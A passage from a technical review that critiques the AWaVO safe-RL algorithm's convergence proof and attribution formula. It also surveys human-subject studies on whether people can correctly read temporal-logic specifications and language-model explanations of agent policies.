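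- The step size is 1/√T, and the critic trains long enough between updates. With the networks in the experiments (two layers of 128 neurons) and a discount factor of 0.99, the theorem's formula gives 128,000 critic iterations.

The proof supports less than the theorem claims. Its bound on the gap contains a term of order

1 / ((1 − γ) m^(H/4)),

where m is the number of neurons in a layer and H the number of layers. This term doesn't shrink as T grows, but it disappears from the last line of the calculation without a reason. If it stays, training approaches the optimum only to within a margin that depends on the network. With two layers, reducing the margin to a tenth takes a hundred times as many neurons per layer. The theorem does mention an error of this kind, but only for the constraints.

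The first theorem also conflicts with the update rule. Its proof treats the policy's reward as rising at every update, but AWaVO sometimes lowers a cost instead. If the cart were driving too fast, such an update would make it brake more and deliver more slowly. An early policy that breaks the speed limit can therefore get more reward than the best policy that respects it. *CRPO* tracks the updates for each constraint separately, and a similar argument might repair AWaVO's proof.

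Finally, the rate applies to the average of all the policies produced during training, while engineers usually deploy the last one. Training could alternate between an unsafe policy and an overcautious one, keep the average cost within the limit, and still end on the unsafe policy. Researchers have since looked for guarantees about the final policy, which they call the last iterate. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) continues this work, which dates back to at least 2023. An engineer who already has a trained policy and a model of the cart can avoid the problem by computing that policy's collision probability directly.

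### Simulated tasks and quadrotor flights

Wang and colleagues compared AWaVO with four other algorithms on four simulated tasks, repeating the training with ten random seeds. In cart-pole, the agent earned a point for each step that the pole stayed up. It received a penalty for entering any of five forbidden zones or letting the pole lean by more than six degrees. The other tasks were Acrobot (a two-part pendulum that has to swing upwards), a two-legged walking robot and a drone. The tolerance was 0.5, which is small compared with the limit of 50 in Acrobot but would be too large for a limit on collision probability.

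AWaVO and CRPO performed best overall. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CRPO matched or slightly outperformed AWaVO in the simulated drone task, but they put more weight on AWaVO's interpretability and handling of uncertainty. PaETS, a Bayesian method that also produces probabilities, was generally unstable in training.

AWaVO's measured convergence rate averaged between 1/√T and 1/T^1.2, faster than the theorem guarantees. That is compatible with an upper bound on the gap, which is all the proof could establish, although the theorem's Θ notation would normally mean that the rate is exactly of the stated order. A good rate on four tasks is useful evidence about the algorithm, but the experiments don't test whether the theorem's assumptions held.

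The researchers then used AWaVO to steer a real quadrotor along set paths, using onboard sensors to detect obstacles and estimate outside forces. It flew in wind without obstacles, among dense obstacles without wind, and among obstacles in wind. They report a slight advantage over PCPO, another constrained algorithm. They don't report one over CRPO, the stronger rival in simulation, so it remains unclear whether, in wind, AWaVO's treatment of uncertainty makes up for CRPO's lead.

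A separate test of scale used the Lorenz 96 system, a simplified weather model. AWaVO inferred the hidden third of up to 1,000 variables in under 400 seconds. The test involved no choice of actions, so it provides evidence only about inference, not about explaining the decisions of a larger controller.

### Attributing a decision to the wind

To explain a decision, AWaVO estimates how strongly a hidden factor L, such as wind, affected the trajectory τ. Given the data D, Wang and colleagues use the formula

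p(τ | L) = p(τ | D) / p(L | D).

For this to be a conditional probability, the numerator has to be the joint probability of the trajectory and the factor. Suppose there is wind with probability 0.2, and the drone follows a certain trajectory with probability 0.8 in wind and 0.2 without it. The joint probability of wind and the trajectory is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Dividing this by the probability of wind, 0.2, gives 0.8, which is correct. The marginal probability of the trajectory, with or without wind, is 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Dividing that by the probability of wind gives 1.6, which can't be a probability.

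Wang and colleagues call p(τ | D) a "joint posterior probability", which suggests the correct reading. But they define it as the product of three terms: the probability that the trajectory is optimal, the probability of its states and actions, and the distribution of the model's parameters. None of these terms includes L, so the definition supports the marginal reading, under which the formula is wrong. They may have meant to include L, and their software may do so.

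The mistake would make rare factors look important. If the drone had a lamp that was lit a tenth of the time and had no effect on its flight, the lamp would score 0.32 / 0.1 = 3.2 under the marginal reading, twice the score of the wind.

Even the corrected formula doesn't measure influence by itself. If the drone followed the trajectory with probability 0.8 whether or not there was wind, the formula would still give 0.8 even though the wind made no difference. Measuring the wind's effect requires comparing this probability with the one for the same situation in calm air.

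The flight example in the appendix comes closer to such a comparison. It plots the "influence" of outside forces along the path of each of the three flights. Obstacles count as a source of these forces because they disturb the air around a drone. At one marked point, the influence was about 0.20 with wind only, 0.18 with obstacles only and 0.40 with both. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two effects roughly add up, and that the decisions in the flight with both had about a 40% probability of being influenced by these forces.

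They also describe the plotted values as "parts of pulse width modulation signals", the electrical pulses that set the speed of the motors. This is a different quantity from the probability that the wind influenced a motor signal, which could be 1 when the wind raised the signal by 40%. The numbers also fit motor signals better than probabilities. If the two influences were independent events with probabilities 0.20 and 0.18, the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.80 × 0.82, or 0.34. Forces roughly add up, and so would the effort of resisting them. The plot may therefore be a reasonable record of how hard the drone was working against the air, which an investigator could use after a crash, but it isn't clear that the plot shows the probability in the formula.

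It is also a single comparison, and all three flights had wind, obstacles or both, so the value without either is unknown. If that value were zero, one could divide the 0.40 fairly using Shapley values, which average what each factor adds over every order of adding them. Wind would add 0.20 if it came first and 0.22 if it came second, an average of 0.21, leaving 0.19 for the obstacles. Andres, Martinez and colleagues (2025) use Shapley values to explain learned quadcopter controllers in *Evaluating reinforcement learning-based neural controllers for quadcopter navigation in windy conditions*.

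Wang and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the critic's probabilities may not be trustworthy, and they were still working on confidence intervals for them. They also ran no study with people. It is therefore unknown whether a pilot or an investigator would understand the plot, or whether its values are accurate enough to be useful.

### Whether a convergence proof explains a decision

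A convergence theorem can't explain why the cart brakes at five cells, since it would apply equally if the cart had learned to brake at six. Wang and colleagues see convergence and its rate as prerequisites for trusting a system and predicting what it can do, and they use the attribution formula to explain its decisions.

A goal-based explanation, such as "the cart braked because braking was the best action for its reward", is faithful only if the policy is close to optimal in the state where the cart braked. The convergence theorem does not guarantee this, because it limits only the average shortfall over whole runs.

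Suppose the cart's only reward is −1 for a collision, and a proof guarantees that a network's collision probability is within 0.01 of the lowest possible. Starting six cells away at speed 2, the safest policy brakes at every step. It is two cells away at speed 2 only if the brake fails twice, which has probability 0.01. From that state, the safest policy crashes with probability 0.19. A network that copied this policy everywhere else but kept its speed in that state would certainly crash from it. Its overall collision probability would rise by 0.01 × 0.81 = 0.0081, so it would still satisfy the guarantee. The proof would be correct, but an investigator would be wrong to explain the crash by saying that the network had chosen the best action.

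## Whether people understand formal explanations

Researchers often call temporal-logic formulas interpretable because each formula has an exact meaning, which determines whether any given run satisfies it. But a person still has to work out which runs do, and someone who knows every symbol in a formula can overlook behaviour that it permits.

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) checked how often researchers test the claim that people can interpret formal specifications. They searched a large academic database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with interpretability, explainability or transparency. Of the 38 results, 25 made this claim. Three of the 25 cited social-science research in support, and none built that research into its method. None reported an experiment in which anyone but its authors tried to interpret the specifications.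 The search used one database and a few keywords, so it may have missed some studies. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the hot-dog robot study by Li and colleagues, which has "interpretable" in its title, as an example of work that assumes people can interpret formal specifications.

### Judging a whole specification

Siu and colleagues then ran the missing experiment with 62 adults. They used a grid-based game of capture the flag, in which a blue robot had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red robots. Participants saw a starting position and an STL specification, and had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that some plan satisfied it and still lost. Each person judged 30 cases after a tutorial with practice questions, and earned money for every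 correct answer.

The cart example shows why this is hard. Suppose the factory wants the cart to stop two cells from the obstacle, and someone proposes the formula F[0,5] (d ≤ 2) ∧ G[0,5] (d ≥ 1). The usual run, with distances 7, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2, satisfies the formula and ends as the factory wants. But if the cart brakes only once, its distances are 7, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, which also satisfy the formula, and it hits the obstacle on the sixth step. A reader who considers only the first run will approve a specification that permits a crash.

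Participants answered correctly in 45% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. That is better than the 33% expected from guessing among three answers, but worse than the roughly 50% they would have scored by always answering "valid", because half of the specifications were valid.

The participants tended to answer "valid". They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. For safety, approving a faulty specification is worse than rejecting a valid one, because every later proof is then about the wrong requirement.

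In each case, some participants saw a raw formula, while others saw an indented English version or a decision tree. The format made no significant difference, although people said afterwards that they preferred the English. Length and nesting made no significant difference either, but the longest specification had only 49 symbols, and there was a slight trend towards more errors on the complicated specifications.

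People were only slightly more confident when they were right, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so their confidence was almost useless as a warning of mistakes. The 13 participants who knew formal methods were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong.

### What trained readers get wrong

Greenman and colleagues began their project after two of them heard a roboticist introduce LTL with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They then surveyed students in an applied logic course and researchers who already knew LTL. The table shows how often people made errors translating short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

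| Group | Errors, formula to English | Errors, English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students (2021) | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers (2021) | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students (2022) | 24% | 47% |

The commonest error in writing formulas was to leave out "always". Suppose an engineer wants the cart to brake whenever it is within five cells at speed 2, and writes

(d ≤ 5 ∧ v = 2) → brake.

Without G in front, the formula constrains only the first state of the run. A cart that starts seven cells away satisfies it whatever happens next, so a model checker would confirm it for a cart that never brakes. Many people misunderstood "until" when reading formulas. Half of the 2021 students wrongly thought "x until y" could be true if y never happened.

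The students in 2022 explained their reasoning aloud, which helped separate misconceptions from slips. The surveys still differ from working practice, because people answered without a real project and mostly without a tool that could check what their formulas meant. Greenman and colleagues reply that a tool would not catch every mistake, since a system and its specification can be wrong in the same way.

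Older experiments with Z, another specification language, suggest the same. According to Siu and colleagues' summary, Vinter and colleagues found that computer scientists trained in Z often fell back on the shortcuts of everyday reasoning, such as treating a case as relevant to a rule because it used the same words. In another study, students on a specification course were right 89% of the time about Z's symbols but only 63% of the time about incomplete operations.

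### Whether checking and feedback help

Students often learn more when they work with material than when they only read it. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach with 55 adults. (Paleja also worked on the tree policies for driving, so some doubts about interpretability come from within the field.) The study used a simpler game, in which a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to an opponent. The specifications used words such as "always" and "eventually" in place of symbols, and participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

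One group answered directly, while the other two first had to draw runs on the grid. Answering "valid" required three runs that satisfied the specification and won, and answering "invalid" required one run that satisfied it and lost. For one of the two drawing groups, a program checked each run and rejected any that broke the specification.

| Condition | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
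| Answer only | 62% | 13 points |
| Draw runs, no feedback | 66% | 16 points |
| Draw runs, with feedback | 67% | 16 points |

The differences were not significant, although people spent roughly twice as long when they drew runs. Overall accuracy was 65%, which is not clearly better than the 45% in the first experiment, because guessing between two answers gives 50%.

With about 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. A rough calculation from the means and standard deviations puts the effect of drawing with feedback between a loss of 6 points and a gain of 16. The result is therefore weak evidence against the method, though even with a 16-point gain, people would get about one answer in five wrong.

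The drawings are more informative than the scores. Without feedback, 34% of the runs broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy. When the specification was invalid, people who drew proper runs were more likely to get the answer wrong. They may have drawn three legal wins and concluded that the specification was valid. The rules made this mistake easy to make. Three examples can't show that every run wins, but a single legal loss proves that a specification is invalid. One participant took a better approach by imagining that the robot was trying to get caught. The bias towards "valid" from the first experiment was not significant in this one, so it may depend on the task.

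### Preference, prediction, error detection and decisions

Validation is only one way to test understanding. Experiments on explanations for reinforcement learning use at least four kinds of measure, and a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the others.

| Measure | Question for the participant | Example for the cart |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Which explanation helps you more? | Do you like the tree or the sentence better? |
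| Prediction | What will the agent do? | Will it brake at four cells and speed 2? |
| Error detection | What is wrong with the policy or the explanation? | Which states make it brake too late? |
| Decision quality | What should you do about it? | Should you approve the cart, or press the stop button now? |

Prediction seems the most objective measure, but if an explanation includes "the cart will brake", a participant can repeat it without understanding anything. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* notes that tests that ask participants to predict the next action therefore cannot use explanations that mention it. It suggests also asking about the agent's goal over the next few actions.

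*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* shows that people's preference for an explanation can differ widely from how well it helps them predict an agent's behaviour. The researchers trained a decision tree to imitate an agent in a simulated search and rescue, took the branch that applied to the current state, and had a language model turn it into an explanation. The 29 participants saw this explanation and three others: a literal rendering of the same branch, one the language model wrote from recorded behaviour without the tree, and one by a human expert.

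Participants' odds of predicting the next action correctly were 4 times as high with the rewritten branch as with no explanation, 14 times as high as with the explanation from recorded behaviour, and 18 times as high as with the literal rendering. If these ratios are comparable, people predicted less accurately with the literal rendering than with no explanation. Participants did not significantly prefer the rewritten branch to the explanation from recorded behaviour. Some said in interviews that they knew the explanation from recorded behaviour did not fit the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more. Participants preferred the expert's explanations to the rewritten branch, although they did not predict significantly better with the expert's explanations.

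Participants also could not spot false statements in the explanations, so a method that relied on these readers to catch errors would have failed. The participants were university students, and experienced operators might be more suspicious.

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a system that lets users ask about an agent's behaviour in order to detect errors. A user describes a behaviour through menus, such as a simulated car starting in lane 1 behind another car and ending in lane 4. The program turns these choices into a temporal-logic formula, which the user never sees, and finds recorded clips that satisfy it. Forty people recruited online had about ten minutes of training and then matched queries to clips and descriptions, with four options each time. About 90% answered correctly on four of the six questions. Nearly all the mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front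 of" or from ignoring a condition on the middle of the clip.

In a second study, Amitai and colleagues report that people with some knowledge of AI were better at finding faults in agents with ASQ-IT than with a fixed selection of clips. But the clips, like the recorded runs used to infer a formula, can't rule out behaviour they don't contain.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) predicts that people who get explanations will be better at finding the causes of an agent's failures. It separately predicts that they will be more satisfied, trust the agent more and find the task less demanding. Higher trust is a questionable measure of success, because a good explanation of a dangerous agent should reduce trust.

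People's decisions are the most important measure for safety, but these experiments cover them least. Some participants decided whether to approve a specification, and those in the study by Shefin and colleagues correctly chose the safer of two agents about four times in five. Neither task resembles that of an operator who has a few seconds to decide whether to stop a machine.

### Easier questions, better tools and expert readers

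Defenders of formal explanations can answer that validating a whole specification is unusually hard because it requires thinking about every run the specification allows, while an investigator who reads a counterexample or a sufficient feature set has to follow only one case. The existing results are consistent with this. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from Greenman and colleagues and found that Greenman's participants judged single runs against a formula more accurately than Siu's participants had judged whole specifications. But Greenman's participants had training and only two possible answers, so the comparison is imperfect. Even if the defenders are right, an engineer who inspects a controller before use still has to validate the whole specification.

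A related objection is that nobody should do the hard task by hand, because a solver could decide whether every plan that satisfies a specification wins the game. Hurley and colleagues accept this but explain that winning stands in for intentions that people can't easily write down, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists".

Another reply is that people need training and tools. The 2024 experiment tested a single session, and the benefits of active learning usually appear over a semester or more. In the Z studies, years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training did, although people who are good at logic may also be more likely to stay in the field. The support for tools is mostly suggestions and testimony. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which shows example signals for a formula so that its writer can notice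 when the formula doesn't mean what they intended. The researchers found it useful in their own work on driving scenarios, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

Hurley and colleagues propose showing people runs that only just satisfy a specification. For the cart, the usual run satisfies the clause G[0,5] (d ≥ 1) with a margin of one cell, while the run that leads to a crash has a margin of zero, so the engineer would have seen the dangerous run in a search for small margins.

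The last reply is that laypeople are the wrong readers, since factories and aviation authorities employ specialists. Researchers have tested this in part. Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly (0.28) with higher scores in the first capture-the-flag experiment, and the second included too few experts to support firm conclusions. The LTL researchers made fewer errors than the students but still got more than a quarter of their formulas wrong. Expertise in logic may also be the wrong kind, and Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers and compliance officers.

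Some recent work asks people to judge example runs instead of formulas. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, call temporal logic "interpretable" but say non-experts can't be expected to judge whether a specification captures exactly what they want. Their program keeps a list of candidate formulas, finds a run that satisfies one but not another, and asks a person whether that run is acceptable. Each answer eliminates every candidate that conflicts with it. On 36 target formulas, the program needed fewer than seven questions on average after ten initial examples.

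For the cart, the program could show the engineer the run that reaches one cell at speed 1, and she would only have to reject it. However, the teacher in these experiments was a simulation that never mislabelled a run. An engineer who mistakenly accepted one bad run would eliminate the correct formula. *CEDAR* (2026), which learns rules such as "mine only at night" for an agent in the game Minecraft, used human corrections, but they all came from one of its authors. It therefore provides no evidence about how often people would disagree over the same run.

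### Translation into plain language

A language model can turn a formula or a branch of a tree into fluent English, and the search-and-rescue study suggests that such translations help people predict what an agent will do. However, the formal guarantee applies only to the formula. For example, a proof that the cart satisfies G (d ≥ 1) does not cover the sentence "the cart always stops in good time", which adds that the cart stops and that it does so early.

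A fixed template avoids such additions because each symbol always becomes the same words. But the template-based English in the first capture-the-flag experiment made no significant difference to accuracy, and the literal rendering did worst in the search-and-rescue study. Rewriting the explanation less literally made it useful but also allowed errors.

Those errors tend to be plausible. In the search-and-rescue task, some agents explored every room before they removed any rubble. The more obvious strategy, clearing rubble and rescuing victims first, sometimes led to the same next step. In 20 such cases, GPT-4 identified the agent's strategy correctly 90% of the time when it had the branch of the tree. Without the branch it was never right, because it assumed the agent was following the more obvious strategy. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* claims no guarantee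 even with the branch, since the tree is only a surrogate for the agent's policy.

One could check a translation by turning the sentence back into a formula and having a solver decide whether the two formulas are equivalent. This would catch "stops in good time", but it would not ensure that a person reads the sentence as the program did. For example, in LTL, "the cart stays at speed 2 until the obstacle is within five cells" allows the cart to keep that speed afterwards, but many English speakers would think it then slows down. Greenman and colleagues met a similar problem with a language that wrote the operator "next" as "after". Students used "after" as they would in English, to join two events, and produced a legal formula with the wrong meaning. Hurley and colleagues left out a full translation for a related reason, citing the finding from the Z studies that everyday wording encourages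 everyday reasoning.

Plain language is less risky when the result doesn't depend on its being exact. Roy and Huang let the teacher add hints in ordinary words, such as that a delivery should follow every pickup. When the program used hints only to decide which candidate formulas to examine first, wrong hints never prevented it from finding the target, because the labelled runs determined which formulas it kept. Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%.
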